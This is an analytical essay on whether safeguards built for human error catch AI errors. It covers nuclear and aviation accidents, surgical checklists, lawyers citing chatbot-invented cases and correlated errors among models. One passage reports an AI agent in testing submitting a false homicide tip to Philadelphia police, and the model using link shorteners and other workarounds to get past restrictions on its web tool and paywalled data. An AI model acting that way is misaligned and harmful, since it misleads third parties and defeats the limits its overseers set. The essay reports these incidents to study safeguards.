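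The simulator results are of little use for estimating error rates on easy tasks. If none of 14 crews fails, the true error probability could be anywhere between about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 8, according to the NRC's calculations. More runs would narrow the range, but an emergency is no longer unfamiliar to a crew that has practised it many times, which makes human responses to novelty unusually hard to measure.

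### How much depends on the analyst?

Methods might disagree because some are better than others, or because different people applied them. To separate the two explanations, Forester, Liao and colleagues (2016) had nine teams apply four methods in *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study*, with at least two teams using each method. Unlike in the earlier study, the teams could visit the American plant and interview its trainers. Four of the plant's crews then went through the accidents in their training simulator.

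Agreement improved, and for most tasks the highest and lowest of the nine estimates differed by a factor of about 10 to 30. The widest gap, a factor of about 1,000, was on the task the teams agreed was the easiest. Teams that used the same method usually came within a factor of ten of each other, but often for different reasons. One might blame a failure mainly on poor diagnosis and another on poor execution, which would lead a plant manager to different remedies.

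Some of the disagreements came from small choices. In one accident, crews had to stop the main coolant pumps and start a backup pump before some seals overheated. All four crews failed. Under one of the methods, increasing the estimated time needed for this task from 7 minutes to 9 raises the error probability from 0.01 to 1, because the crew no longer has enough time. Two teams using that method estimated 6 minutes and 8.5 minutes. For the same task, two teams using another method interviewed the trainers. One concluded that the crews' experience would help them, while the other concluded that their training was inadequate.

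Even the label a team chose for a problem could affect its estimate. Two teams using the same method noticed that a misleading flow reading might confuse operators. One labeled this as complexity, which allows a multiplier of up to 5, and the other as a display fault, which allows up to 50. The NRC attributes such differences partly to vague guidance, which better manuals could improve. It also suggests that analysts may have agreed more closely in this study partly because some of them had learned from taking part in the earlier one.

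Four crews are too few to show which team's figures were closest to the truth. But the two studies are fairly consistent about what specialists can do. They can usually tell hard tasks from easy ones and estimate an error rate to within a factor of ten or so, but they tend to be too optimistic about complicated situations in which crews have to work out what is wrong. Some human errors are much easier to forecast than those in nuclear emergencies. Crash rates for new drivers, for example, come from data on hundreds of thousands of people on ordinary roads. The argument depends on less common situations, where the evidence is weaker.

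### Two failed assumptions about pilots

Aviation has studied human error for longer than almost any other industry, and its designers often plan for a pilot to step in when equipment fails. Two sets of accidents show how those plans can go wrong. These accidents are famous because they were so severe, which means they can't show how often such plans fail, but investigators examined them in unusual detail.

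On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand while the captain was resting. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to set a known nose angle and engine power and wait for the readings to return, which they did within about a minute. Instead, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

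A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never said that they were in a stall. The warning then became misleading. Its designers had programmed it to ignore readings at very low speeds, so it stopped when the stall was at its worst and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

The French investigators examined 13 earlier flights on which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings. Several of those crews had also failed to recognise the problem, but all of them had kept control. A designer could not have ruled out a serious risk from that record, because even if each crew had a one in five chance of losing control, all 13 would still keep it about 5% of the time.

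In their 2012 final report, the investigators found a more general weakness in the industry's safety planning, which assumed that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then diagnose the fault well enough to choose the right procedure. The crew of flight 447 did neither, and every later step in the plan depended on both. The investigators could explain the pilot's first sharp pull as a reaction to surprise, but found it much harder to explain why the pilot kept pulling. So even with the voice recording and a complete record of the flight, they could only partly explain the most important error.

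Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after Boeing relied on a similar assumption. The 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, which could push the nose down. A false reading from a single sensor could set it off repeatedly. The crashes of Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019 killed 346 people in total.

Boeing's safety assessment considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would recognise the tail's movement, pull back on the controls, correct the tail's position with a switch and, if the problem continued, turn off the electric motor using a procedure they already knew. Test pilots tried this in a simulator, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) pointed out in September 2019 that the tests reproduced only the tail's movement and not the sensor fault behind it. In the accidents, the fault also triggered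 a stall warning that shook the control column, as well as alerts about airspeed and altitude. The crews had to make sense of all this at once, and they did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB asked regulators to make manufacturers consider the combined effect of all the alerts that a failure could produce.

There were signs that the assumption was too optimistic. A congressional investigation later reported that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and described the result as catastrophic. The day before the first crash, a different Lion Air crew met the same fault on the same aircraft. They turned off the motor and landed safely, with the help of a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. So crews could manage the failure, but it was unsafe to assume that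 every crew would.

The catalogue already included every condition that hurt these pilots. HEART has multipliers for unfamiliar situations, shortage of time and ambiguous feedback, and engineers had known about the dangers of too many simultaneous alarms since at least the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. An analyst who had imagined the right scenario, with every alarm sounding, could have estimated a high chance of failure. But planners had trouble imagining that scenario, and a list of human weaknesses doesn't solve that problem. People who try to foresee which unusual input will make a machine fail have much the same trouble.

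### When the target is rare

Some human errors are more predictable than this, but only to someone who knows about an effect that researchers measured fairly recently. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task a bit like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the pictures did. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*.

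The tools were no harder to see in the second case, but their frequency had changed, and frequency is part of a training distribution. A security manager who tested staff on bags, half of which contained a weapon, might expect them to miss 7% of weapons. If the volunteers' results carried over, the same staff would miss 30% at a checkpoint where weapons were rare.

Researchers have disagreed about the cause. People who rarely find anything tend to give up each search sooner, and they also need more evidence before they say that something is there, which reduces false alarms. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff argued in 2007 that many of the misses were slips, in which people were so used to pressing the "no" key that they pressed it before they could stop themselves. When they let volunteers correct their previous answer, most of the effect disappeared. But later experiments with more realistic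 images of bags still found the effect when people could correct themselves, so slips are probably only part of the explanation.

The effect also occurs in experts. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 normal ones to the ordinary work of a breast-screening clinic over several months, so that cancers remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When radiologists from the same clinic read the same cases as a single set, in which half had cancer, they missed 12%. If 50 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer, those rates would mean 15 missed cancers rather than 6.

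Planners can allow for this failure because they know its direction and rough size. Airports already do so by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners see. The same effect may well apply to people who check an accurate AI system's work, since they too are looking for something rare. Anyone who uses a test full of errors to estimate how many errors these checkers will catch will probably be too optimistic.

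## Do safeguards built for human error catch machine errors?

A pharmacist can notice that a dose is ten times too high without knowing why the doctor wrote it. Many institutional safeguards against human error likewise catch mistakes whatever their cause. If all safeguards did, it would matter much less that machines make mistakes for unfamiliar reasons, but some work only because people get tired, fear disgrace or take their time, and those may do little when a machine does the job.

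### Layers with holes

The psychologist James Reason popularised the *Swiss cheese model* of accidents, in which an organisation's defences are like slices of cheese, one behind another. Every slice has holes, and an error does harm only if it passes through a hole in every slice. In a hospital, a wrong dose reaches the patient only if both the pharmacist who dispenses it and the nurse who gives it miss the error. If each missed one error in ten, and their misses were unrelated, one wrong dose in a hundred would reach the patient.

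Real defences are usually weaker than that. Reason distinguished *active failures*, which are mistakes by people in direct contact with the patient or the controls, from *latent conditions*, which are weaknesses that managers and designers created earlier. Understaffing, for example, is a latent condition that can make the pharmacist and the nurse hurry on the same day and miss the same error.

Safeguards against human error take several forms. Checklists guard against memory lapses. Second readers catch what the first reader overlooked, and many European screening programmes have two radiologists examine each mammogram for this reason. *Separation of duties* guards against both fraud and error by, for example, preventing the clerk who requests a payment from approving it. Appeals let the person harmed point out a mistake that others missed.

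The technology writer Om Malik argued in April 2026 that the Swiss cheese model does not fit AI, because it assumes that errors are made by people whom an organisation can understand, retrain and hold accountable. This seems only partly right. Reason offered the model as an alternative to blaming and retraining individuals, and a nurse who compares a tablet with the prescription will catch a robot's dispensing error as easily as a pharmacist's. Malik also observes that the layers work because people know the shape of the holes, and this is a more serious objection. Designers put checks where they expect errors, so an error that nobody expected may go unchecked.

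Some organisations try to prepare for errors they have never seen. In the 1980s and 1990s, Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and other dangerous operations that had very few accidents, and called them *high-reliability organisations*. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich summarises how these organisations work in AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019). They investigate every near miss, and treat a lack of near misses as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. They hire people with different backgrounds so that somebody will question the obvious explanation of an odd event. A few staff always keep track of the whole operation, teams practise improvising, and anyone can stop the work.

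None of these habits depends on the error coming from a person. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, a cruiser with a highly automated air defence system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The US Navy then overhauled crew training for such ships and adopted many of these practices.

Dietterich concludes that nobody should use AI where the people around it cannot be highly reliable. The South Wales police tried face recognition at 15 public events, where it correctly picked out 234 wanted people and raised 2,451 false alarms. Even with 91% of alarms false, police at an event can check each one before acting, but an officer with the same software in a body camera has no time to do so when facing someone who may be armed.

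The evidence for these practices is weaker than their reputation suggests. The researchers mostly chose organisations that already had good safety records, so they couldn't show that the practices produced those records. The political scientist Scott Sagan later searched the archives of the US nuclear weapons command, which also appeared to have a good safety record, and found a long series of near-accidents.

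### Surgical checklists

Researchers have tested surgical checklists much more directly. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Staff confirm who the patient is and which operation they need, ask about allergies, and count the instruments and sponges.

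Alex Haynes and colleagues introduced this checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries and published the results in 2009. They compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 after it. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, and the staff knew researchers were watching them. The share of patients who received all of six basic safety measures rose from 34% to 57%, so 43% still missed at least one.

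Results in ordinary use were less impressive. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in Ontario, in the three months before and after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Either change could easily be due to chance. The margin of error for deaths runs from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, which is compatible with a modest benefit but not with a gain as large as Haynes and colleagues reported.

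Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, since their death rate was already below the rate that the eight hospitals reached with the checklist. They may also have used the checklist badly. The hospitals reported almost perfect compliance, but nobody in the study watched the teams. When Stephanie Russ and colleagues watched teams at five English hospitals, the teams checked about two-thirds of the items on average. At least one team member was absent in more than 40% of cases, and in more than 70% the team did not properly pause or concentrate.

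In a Norwegian trial that introduced the checklist to surgical departments in random order, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The checklist probably does prevent harm when staff use it properly, but requiring it doesn't ensure that they will. People who argue that machine errors are harder to guard against tend to assume that institutions have human error under control. A fair comparison would account for how often staff don't properly follow the safeguards institutions already have.

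### Court cases that never happened

Courts offer an unusually public example of a new kind of error, in which lawyers cite cases that a chatbot invented. A legal citation usually gives the volume and page where a decision appears. Before chatbots, lawyers normally got those details by finding the decision, so a complete citation was good evidence that the case existed. The mistakes lawyers expected from each other involved real cases, such as misquoting a decision, exaggerating what it settled, or missing that a higher court had overturned it. Since the 19th century, publishers have sold *citators*, which track how later courts treated each case. Looking up an invented case in a citator would have exposed it, but a busy lawyer with no reason to doubt that the case existed could easily skip that step.

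A language model can produce a complete citation without having found a source. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that made this famous, a lawyer for a passenger suing an airline used ChatGPT to find precedents, and it invented several. A colleague who should have been a second check signed the brief without reading the cases. About two weeks after it was filed, the airline's lawyers told the court they couldn't find the decisions. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes. When the judge demanded copies, the passenger's lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had written.

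In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes him as saying that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", which refers to the rule on what lawyers certify when they sign a filing.

The safeguard that worked in *Mata* was an opponent with the money and motive to look up every case. In other courts, such errors have made it into rulings. In 2025, a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling because the trial judge had relied on two nonexistent cases in an order that the husband's lawyer had apparently drafted. The same year, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors and later said that staff members had used chatbots.

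### Counting the fakes

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI had invented. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 by mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 the total was 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks notes that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

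The pace now seems to be slowing. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. At that rate the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin attributes the slowdown to better models and tools.

The recent figures will probably rise, though. The four numbers for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. But the database held only 712 cases when Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* described it in December 2025. Charlotin therefore seems to have found more than 200 older cases since then, and may find a similar number from 2026. A decline is plausible, because leading models invent fewer cases and can look up real ones, but the latest fall is less steep than it appears.

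Charlotin doesn't consider invented cases a major problem because there are so few. US courts alone receive tens of millions of new cases a year, so the known fakes are a tiny share. But the database can't give an error rate, because it includes only fakes that a court noticed and wrote about. It leaves out fakes that nobody spotted and those that a lawyer quietly withdrew after an opponent spotted them.

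Many errors can get past journals when nobody has a motive to check for them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimated that AI had invented 146,932 references from 2025 alone. Moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. Lawyers have more reason to check than reviewers do, because exposing an invented reference may win them the case, while a reviewer loses nothing by letting one through.

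### How courts have adapted

Courts first responded by punishing lawyers. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes how a federal judge removed a California lawyer from an insurance case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, after three filings with fictitious or inaccurate citations. Courts have also begun to require citation checks explicitly. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule under which anyone filing a document must verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

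Computers can do the first half of that check. The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free service that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its records and flags those it can't find. Hicks, who writes for the project, matches common AI mistakes with the checks that catch them:

| Mistake | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Automatic lookup |
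| The case is real but doesn't support the point | Careful reading of the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator |
| The argument gives away a point that the client needed | A lawyer who knows the client and the case |

Only the first of these mistakes, inventing a case, was unusual among lawyers before chatbots, and it is now the easiest to catch. This counts against the argument that strange errors are hard to plan around. Invented cases surprised people in 2023, but once people knew that models produced them, a programmer could write a test for them without knowing why it happened. Lawyers were already making the other three mistakes before chatbots, and finding those still takes a knowledgeable person's time.

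Research tools that retrieve real documents before answering reduce the first mistake but not necessarily the second. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which such tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The tools have changed since those tests, but an answer that links to a real case can still look as if someone has checked it.

Organisations can also treat checking as a formality, as surgical teams did. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. After learning that some quotations in a filing did not exist, the lawyer removed the quotation marks and refiled, but the new version still misdescribed what the cases had decided. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 but did not penalise the firm.

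### Why people accept wrong answers

The lawyers in *Mata* could have checked their citations in a few minutes. Their failure to do so is an example of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. This bias matters because the usual safeguard against an AI system's mistakes is a person who reviews its work.

Experience reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. These figures don't measure how the radiologists would have done alone, but it is hard to believe that the experienced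 ones would have got only 46% right.

Training doesn't seem to prevent this either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and half of them received advice with errors planted in three of the cases. That group scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. The trial was small, and real advice is wrong much less than half the time. But the low-prevalence effect suggests that rarer errors might be even easier to miss.

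Part of the trouble is that good writing used to be a sign of knowledge. A person who can write a clear, detailed account of airline liability has probably studied it, so a supervisor can reasonably spend less time checking that account than a muddled one. The supervisor is relying on the shared learning curve, which doesn't hold for a language model, because its prose is about as fluent when it is wrong. In experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025), people were more confident in a model's answers when the explanations were longer, even though those answers were no more accurate. Persuasive but wrong recommendations swayed the graders in the Boston Consulting Group experiment in much the same way.

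Designers can weaken the false signal. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions using an AI search tool. When the tool's responses included first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and answered more questions correctly. This helps only if the hedges appear on the responses that are more likely to be wrong, since users would learn to ignore hedges that appeared on every response.

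People can also trust machines too little. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often refused to use it, even after seeing it outperform a human forecaster. Malik thinks we swing between trusting AI too much while it works and rejecting it outright when it fails. So a manager can't assume that a human reviewer will be too lenient. The reviewer may be influenced as much by what the system did last time as by the work under review.

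### A false tip to the police

In a test on 18 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page that described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model filled in the form and submitted it, and no reviewer noticed the error for more than two months.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the message, in which the model claimed to recall "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

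The tip did no known harm because the site's process marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). A safeguard that predates AI agents therefore stopped a machine's error, but we don't know why, because the police have not explained what triggered the spam label. The same process might have discarded an equally vague message from a real witness. It probably did not check whether the tip was true. Detectives would presumably have done that later, which would have taken time and perhaps distressed the victim's family.

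The developer's own layer of safeguards failed for much longer. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and published an account on 9 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. The evidence was in Anthropic's logs the whole time, so the failure was in not reading them sooner. A high-reliability organisation would have treated ten weeks without an anomaly as a reason to read them.

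A person would have had other reasons not to send such a tip. Knowingly giving false information to the police is a crime in Pennsylvania, and most people would be ashamed to mislead a murder inquiry. An office worker whose boss said "don't submit anything destructive" would almost certainly have understood this to cover invented evidence. The instructions left out a rule that people normally infer from common sense, so nobody had needed to write it down before.

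### Which safeguards carry over

Limited permissions carry over well from humans to AI because they don't depend on the motives or judgement of whoever they restrict. *The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay from the Collective Intelligence Project, compares an AI agent to a bank teller. The bank withholds the keys to the vault, caps transactions and sets off an alarm when a pattern looks unusual, rather than relying on the teller's training to prevent every fraud. Anthropic responded to the Philadelphia tip in a similar way, switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

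However, a limit has to hold even when the system it restrains tries to get around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes Claude using link shorteners to get around restrictions on its web tool, and working around barriers to data that required a fee or an access token. Most clerks assume a locked door means they shouldn't go through. A rule that relies on this assumption is weaker for an agent that keeps looking for another way to finish its task, so the designer has to enforce the limit in the surrounding software and test it as an attacker would.

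Independent checks still work for machine errors when they compare the output with something outside the system, as when someone looks up a citation or a nurse reads the label. Asking the same source again is a poor substitute, as the lawyer in *Mata* found. Separation of duties is similarly weak if one model writes a payment request and a copy of that model approves it, because the copy may well make the same error.

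Safeguards against fatigue don't reduce a machine's errors. A rest break may help a tired clerk who has misread a form, but in tests by Kelly and colleagues, about half of the models' shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on every attempt, so retrying them later would not have helped. Organisations should probably give the breaks to the people who review the machine's work, whose job may now be mainly to look for rare errors.

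Shame and liability can affect a model only through people. The programmer Simon Willison had hoped that publicity about the first invented citations would "inoculate" lawyers against the mistake. Willison (2025), in *AI Hallucination Cases*, called that assumption naive, and the count of such cases has grown more than tenfold since. Even getting caught doesn't always work, as Masnick shows in *ai hallucinations*, which describes lawyers who were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief with more of them. But we can't see how many lawyers did start checking, and the threat of a fine gives them a good reason to. Liability at least has a clear target in court, where somebody must sign each filing, but nobody signed the Philadelphia tip.

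Safeguards that depend on decisions being made slowly may be the hardest to adapt. An appeal corrects one decision at a time, which is tolerable when each official makes a few decisions a day and different officials make different mistakes. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a computer system to accuse tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 cases decided without human involvement and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. The accused had a right to appeal, but many never saw the notice or missed the deadline.

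That system followed fixed rules instead of learning from examples, so its errors were in principle easy to find. An official who checked 20 randomly chosen accusations in the first week would probably have found that about 18 or 19 were wrong.

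## Do AI systems fail together more than people do?

Second readers, co-pilots and backup computers are useful only if they sometimes get a case right when the first person or system gets it wrong. They offer much less protection when there are *correlated errors*, meaning that both people or systems get the same cases wrong more often than they would if their errors were independent. But one system's failure is then a sign that the other may fail too, so machines that fail together could be easier to predict than people, although harder to back up.

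### The chance that both checkers fail

If two checkers each fail on a share p of cases, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, the chance that both fail on the same case is

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the overlap we would see if the failures were unrelated, and the second is the extra overlap. For equally accurate checkers, ρ equals κ, the measure of error consistency.

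| Correlation (ρ) | Both fail, if each fails 1% of the time | Both fail, if each fails 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 5.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 12% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 18.4% |

An engineer who multiplies two checkers' failure rates to estimate how often both will fail can be badly wrong if the failures are correlated, especially if both checkers are very reliable. With a correlation of 0.5, a joint failure is about fifty times as likely as it would be under independence when each checker fails 1% of the time, but only three times as likely when each fails 20% of the time.

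### Twenty-seven programmers, one specification

People's errors are far from independent. In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority answer. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

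Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and the published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. In one pair, from different universities, one program failed 323 tests and the other failed 936, including all 323 that the first failed. Their failures had a correlation of about 0.59, whereas chance would usually have produced no overlap. Many other pairs never failed together.

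About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in theory but can give wrong answers when a computer rounds numbers. The students had worked separately, but they gave similar answers when the researchers asked which parts they had found hardest.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) gave the same specification to AI coding agents from several companies. Of 69 attempts in three programming languages, 48 passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs then failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with 115 expected if they had failed independently. That is 3.7 times the expected number, against about ten times for the students, so the AI programs seem to have failed together less.

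That comparison is misleading because it counts a test once, no matter how many programs fail it. Twenty-one of the AI programs failed at least one test, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed exactly the same tests. Twenty-one of the students' programs also failed at least one test, but each failed a different number, so no two can have failed exactly the same tests. Many of the agents made the same geometrical mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them.

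Majority voting still reduced failures. The average AI program failed 387 times, while the average group of three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the average group would have failed less than once. This comparison covers only one small program, so it can't show how people and AI compare in general. The models may also have trained on earlier attempts at the program, since its specification has been public for decades.

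### Rival models with the same wrong answer

When two models give different wrong answers, the user can at least see that something is wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard of 71 models, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Random picking is a low baseline, though, because people also find some wrong options more tempting than others.

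Pairs of models agreed on more of their errors if they came from the same company, shared an underlying architecture or were similar in size. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This makes it less useful to buy two of the best models so that one can check the other.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model (90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

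Models are often used to mark other models' work, and shared errors also distort those marks. Kim and colleagues found that a model gives too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it marks their shared mistakes as correct. Using a more expensive model as the marker may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that two different kinds of AI judge made many of the same errors, and still did when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier model.

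Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms had ranked people at random. But 20 competent recruiters would also agree about applicants who lacked the qualifications. To tell whether the models fail together more than people do, we would need to know how many applicants 20 human recruiters would exclude.

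Rival models also seem to make similar errors when they forecast events. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people's errors, but on different questions.

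Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data, because the models made their forecasts in 2025 about questions that had closed as early as 2019. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probably leaked because all three models were extremely confident and right. Removing these questions raised the average correlation only from 0.77 to 0.78.

The way Spiro measured error is a bigger problem. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Every forecaster faces the same outcome, and this alone pushes their errors in the same direction. If three people answered "50%" to every question, their errors would have a correlation of 1, even though they shared no false belief. The models may well share more errors than people do, but a fair test would calculate the human figure in the same way on the same questions.

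### Is it the models or the questions?

A mix of easy and hard questions can also make models look more alike than they are. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Two models each fail 10% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones, and within each half their failures are unrelated. Both models then fail together on 1% of the easy questions and 25% of the hard ones, which is 13% of the whole test. Each model fails 30% of the test, so if their failures were unrelated across all the questions, they would fail together on only 9%. The difference gives a correlation of about 0.19.

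Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. *Monoculture* is the usual name for too much similarity between models. They adjusted for question difficulty using a version of item response theory, a mathematical method that exam designers use. Much of the excess agreement then disappeared, and some pairs of models on the smaller leaderboard agreed slightly less than expected.

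Their correction can also hide real similarity, because it estimates a question's difficulty from how many models get it wrong. If every model in the study has the same blind spot, the affected questions will just look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, their errors seemed unrelated, but a correlation between those errors appeared as the researchers added other companies' models. On the larger and more varied leaderboard, some excess agreement remained after the correction, and it seemed to depend on who had built the models. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any amount of agreement, so researchers have to justify their choice of baseline on other grounds.

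Why two checkers fail on the same cases makes little difference to someone choosing a backup. The joint-failure formula uses the raw correlation, and when both checkers fail on a hard case, the harm is the same as when they fail because of a shared blind spot. The objection matters more when we compare machines with people, because people fail on hard cases too. It also applies to the students' programs, since Knight and Leveson assumed that every test was equally likely to make a given program fail.

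The best comparison gives people and machines the same items. In the image experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, κ averaged 0.33 for pairs of people and was 0.71 for one pair of networks. If those correlations held for checkers that each fail 1% of the time, the two networks would fail together about twice as often as two people. The networks date from 2020 or earlier, so this is only a rough guide to current models.

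### Copies of one model

An organisation that replaces thirty clerks with AI will probably use thirty copies of one model, not thirty rival models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much such copies add to each other. They asked 15 models for rough estimates of 529 quantities and compared the errors. Two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, and answers from different models had a correlation of 0.591. A standard formula converts a correlation into the number of independent answers that a group is worth:

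effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Thirty answers from one model are equivalent to 1.10 independent answers. Thirty answers as correlated as those from different models would be equivalent to 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had been independent and had no shared bias on any question.

Discussion between the copies did not help much either. After three rounds of debate, their answers were 93% less spread out, but the error they shared had barely changed. A manager might easily mistake this agreement for accuracy. Groups of different models with similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than groups of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model alone. These were fairly small, openly available models with extended reasoning switched off, so the exact figures may not apply to the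 leading ones.

Copies also make poor backups for each other in programming. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Voting among five programs from one model achieved 24% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 44% for programs from different models. The share of pairs that failed together significantly more often than chance rose from 66% on ordinary tests to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem permits. This suggests that backups are weakest on unusual inputs, where they are most needed if the argument about unfamiliar situations is right.

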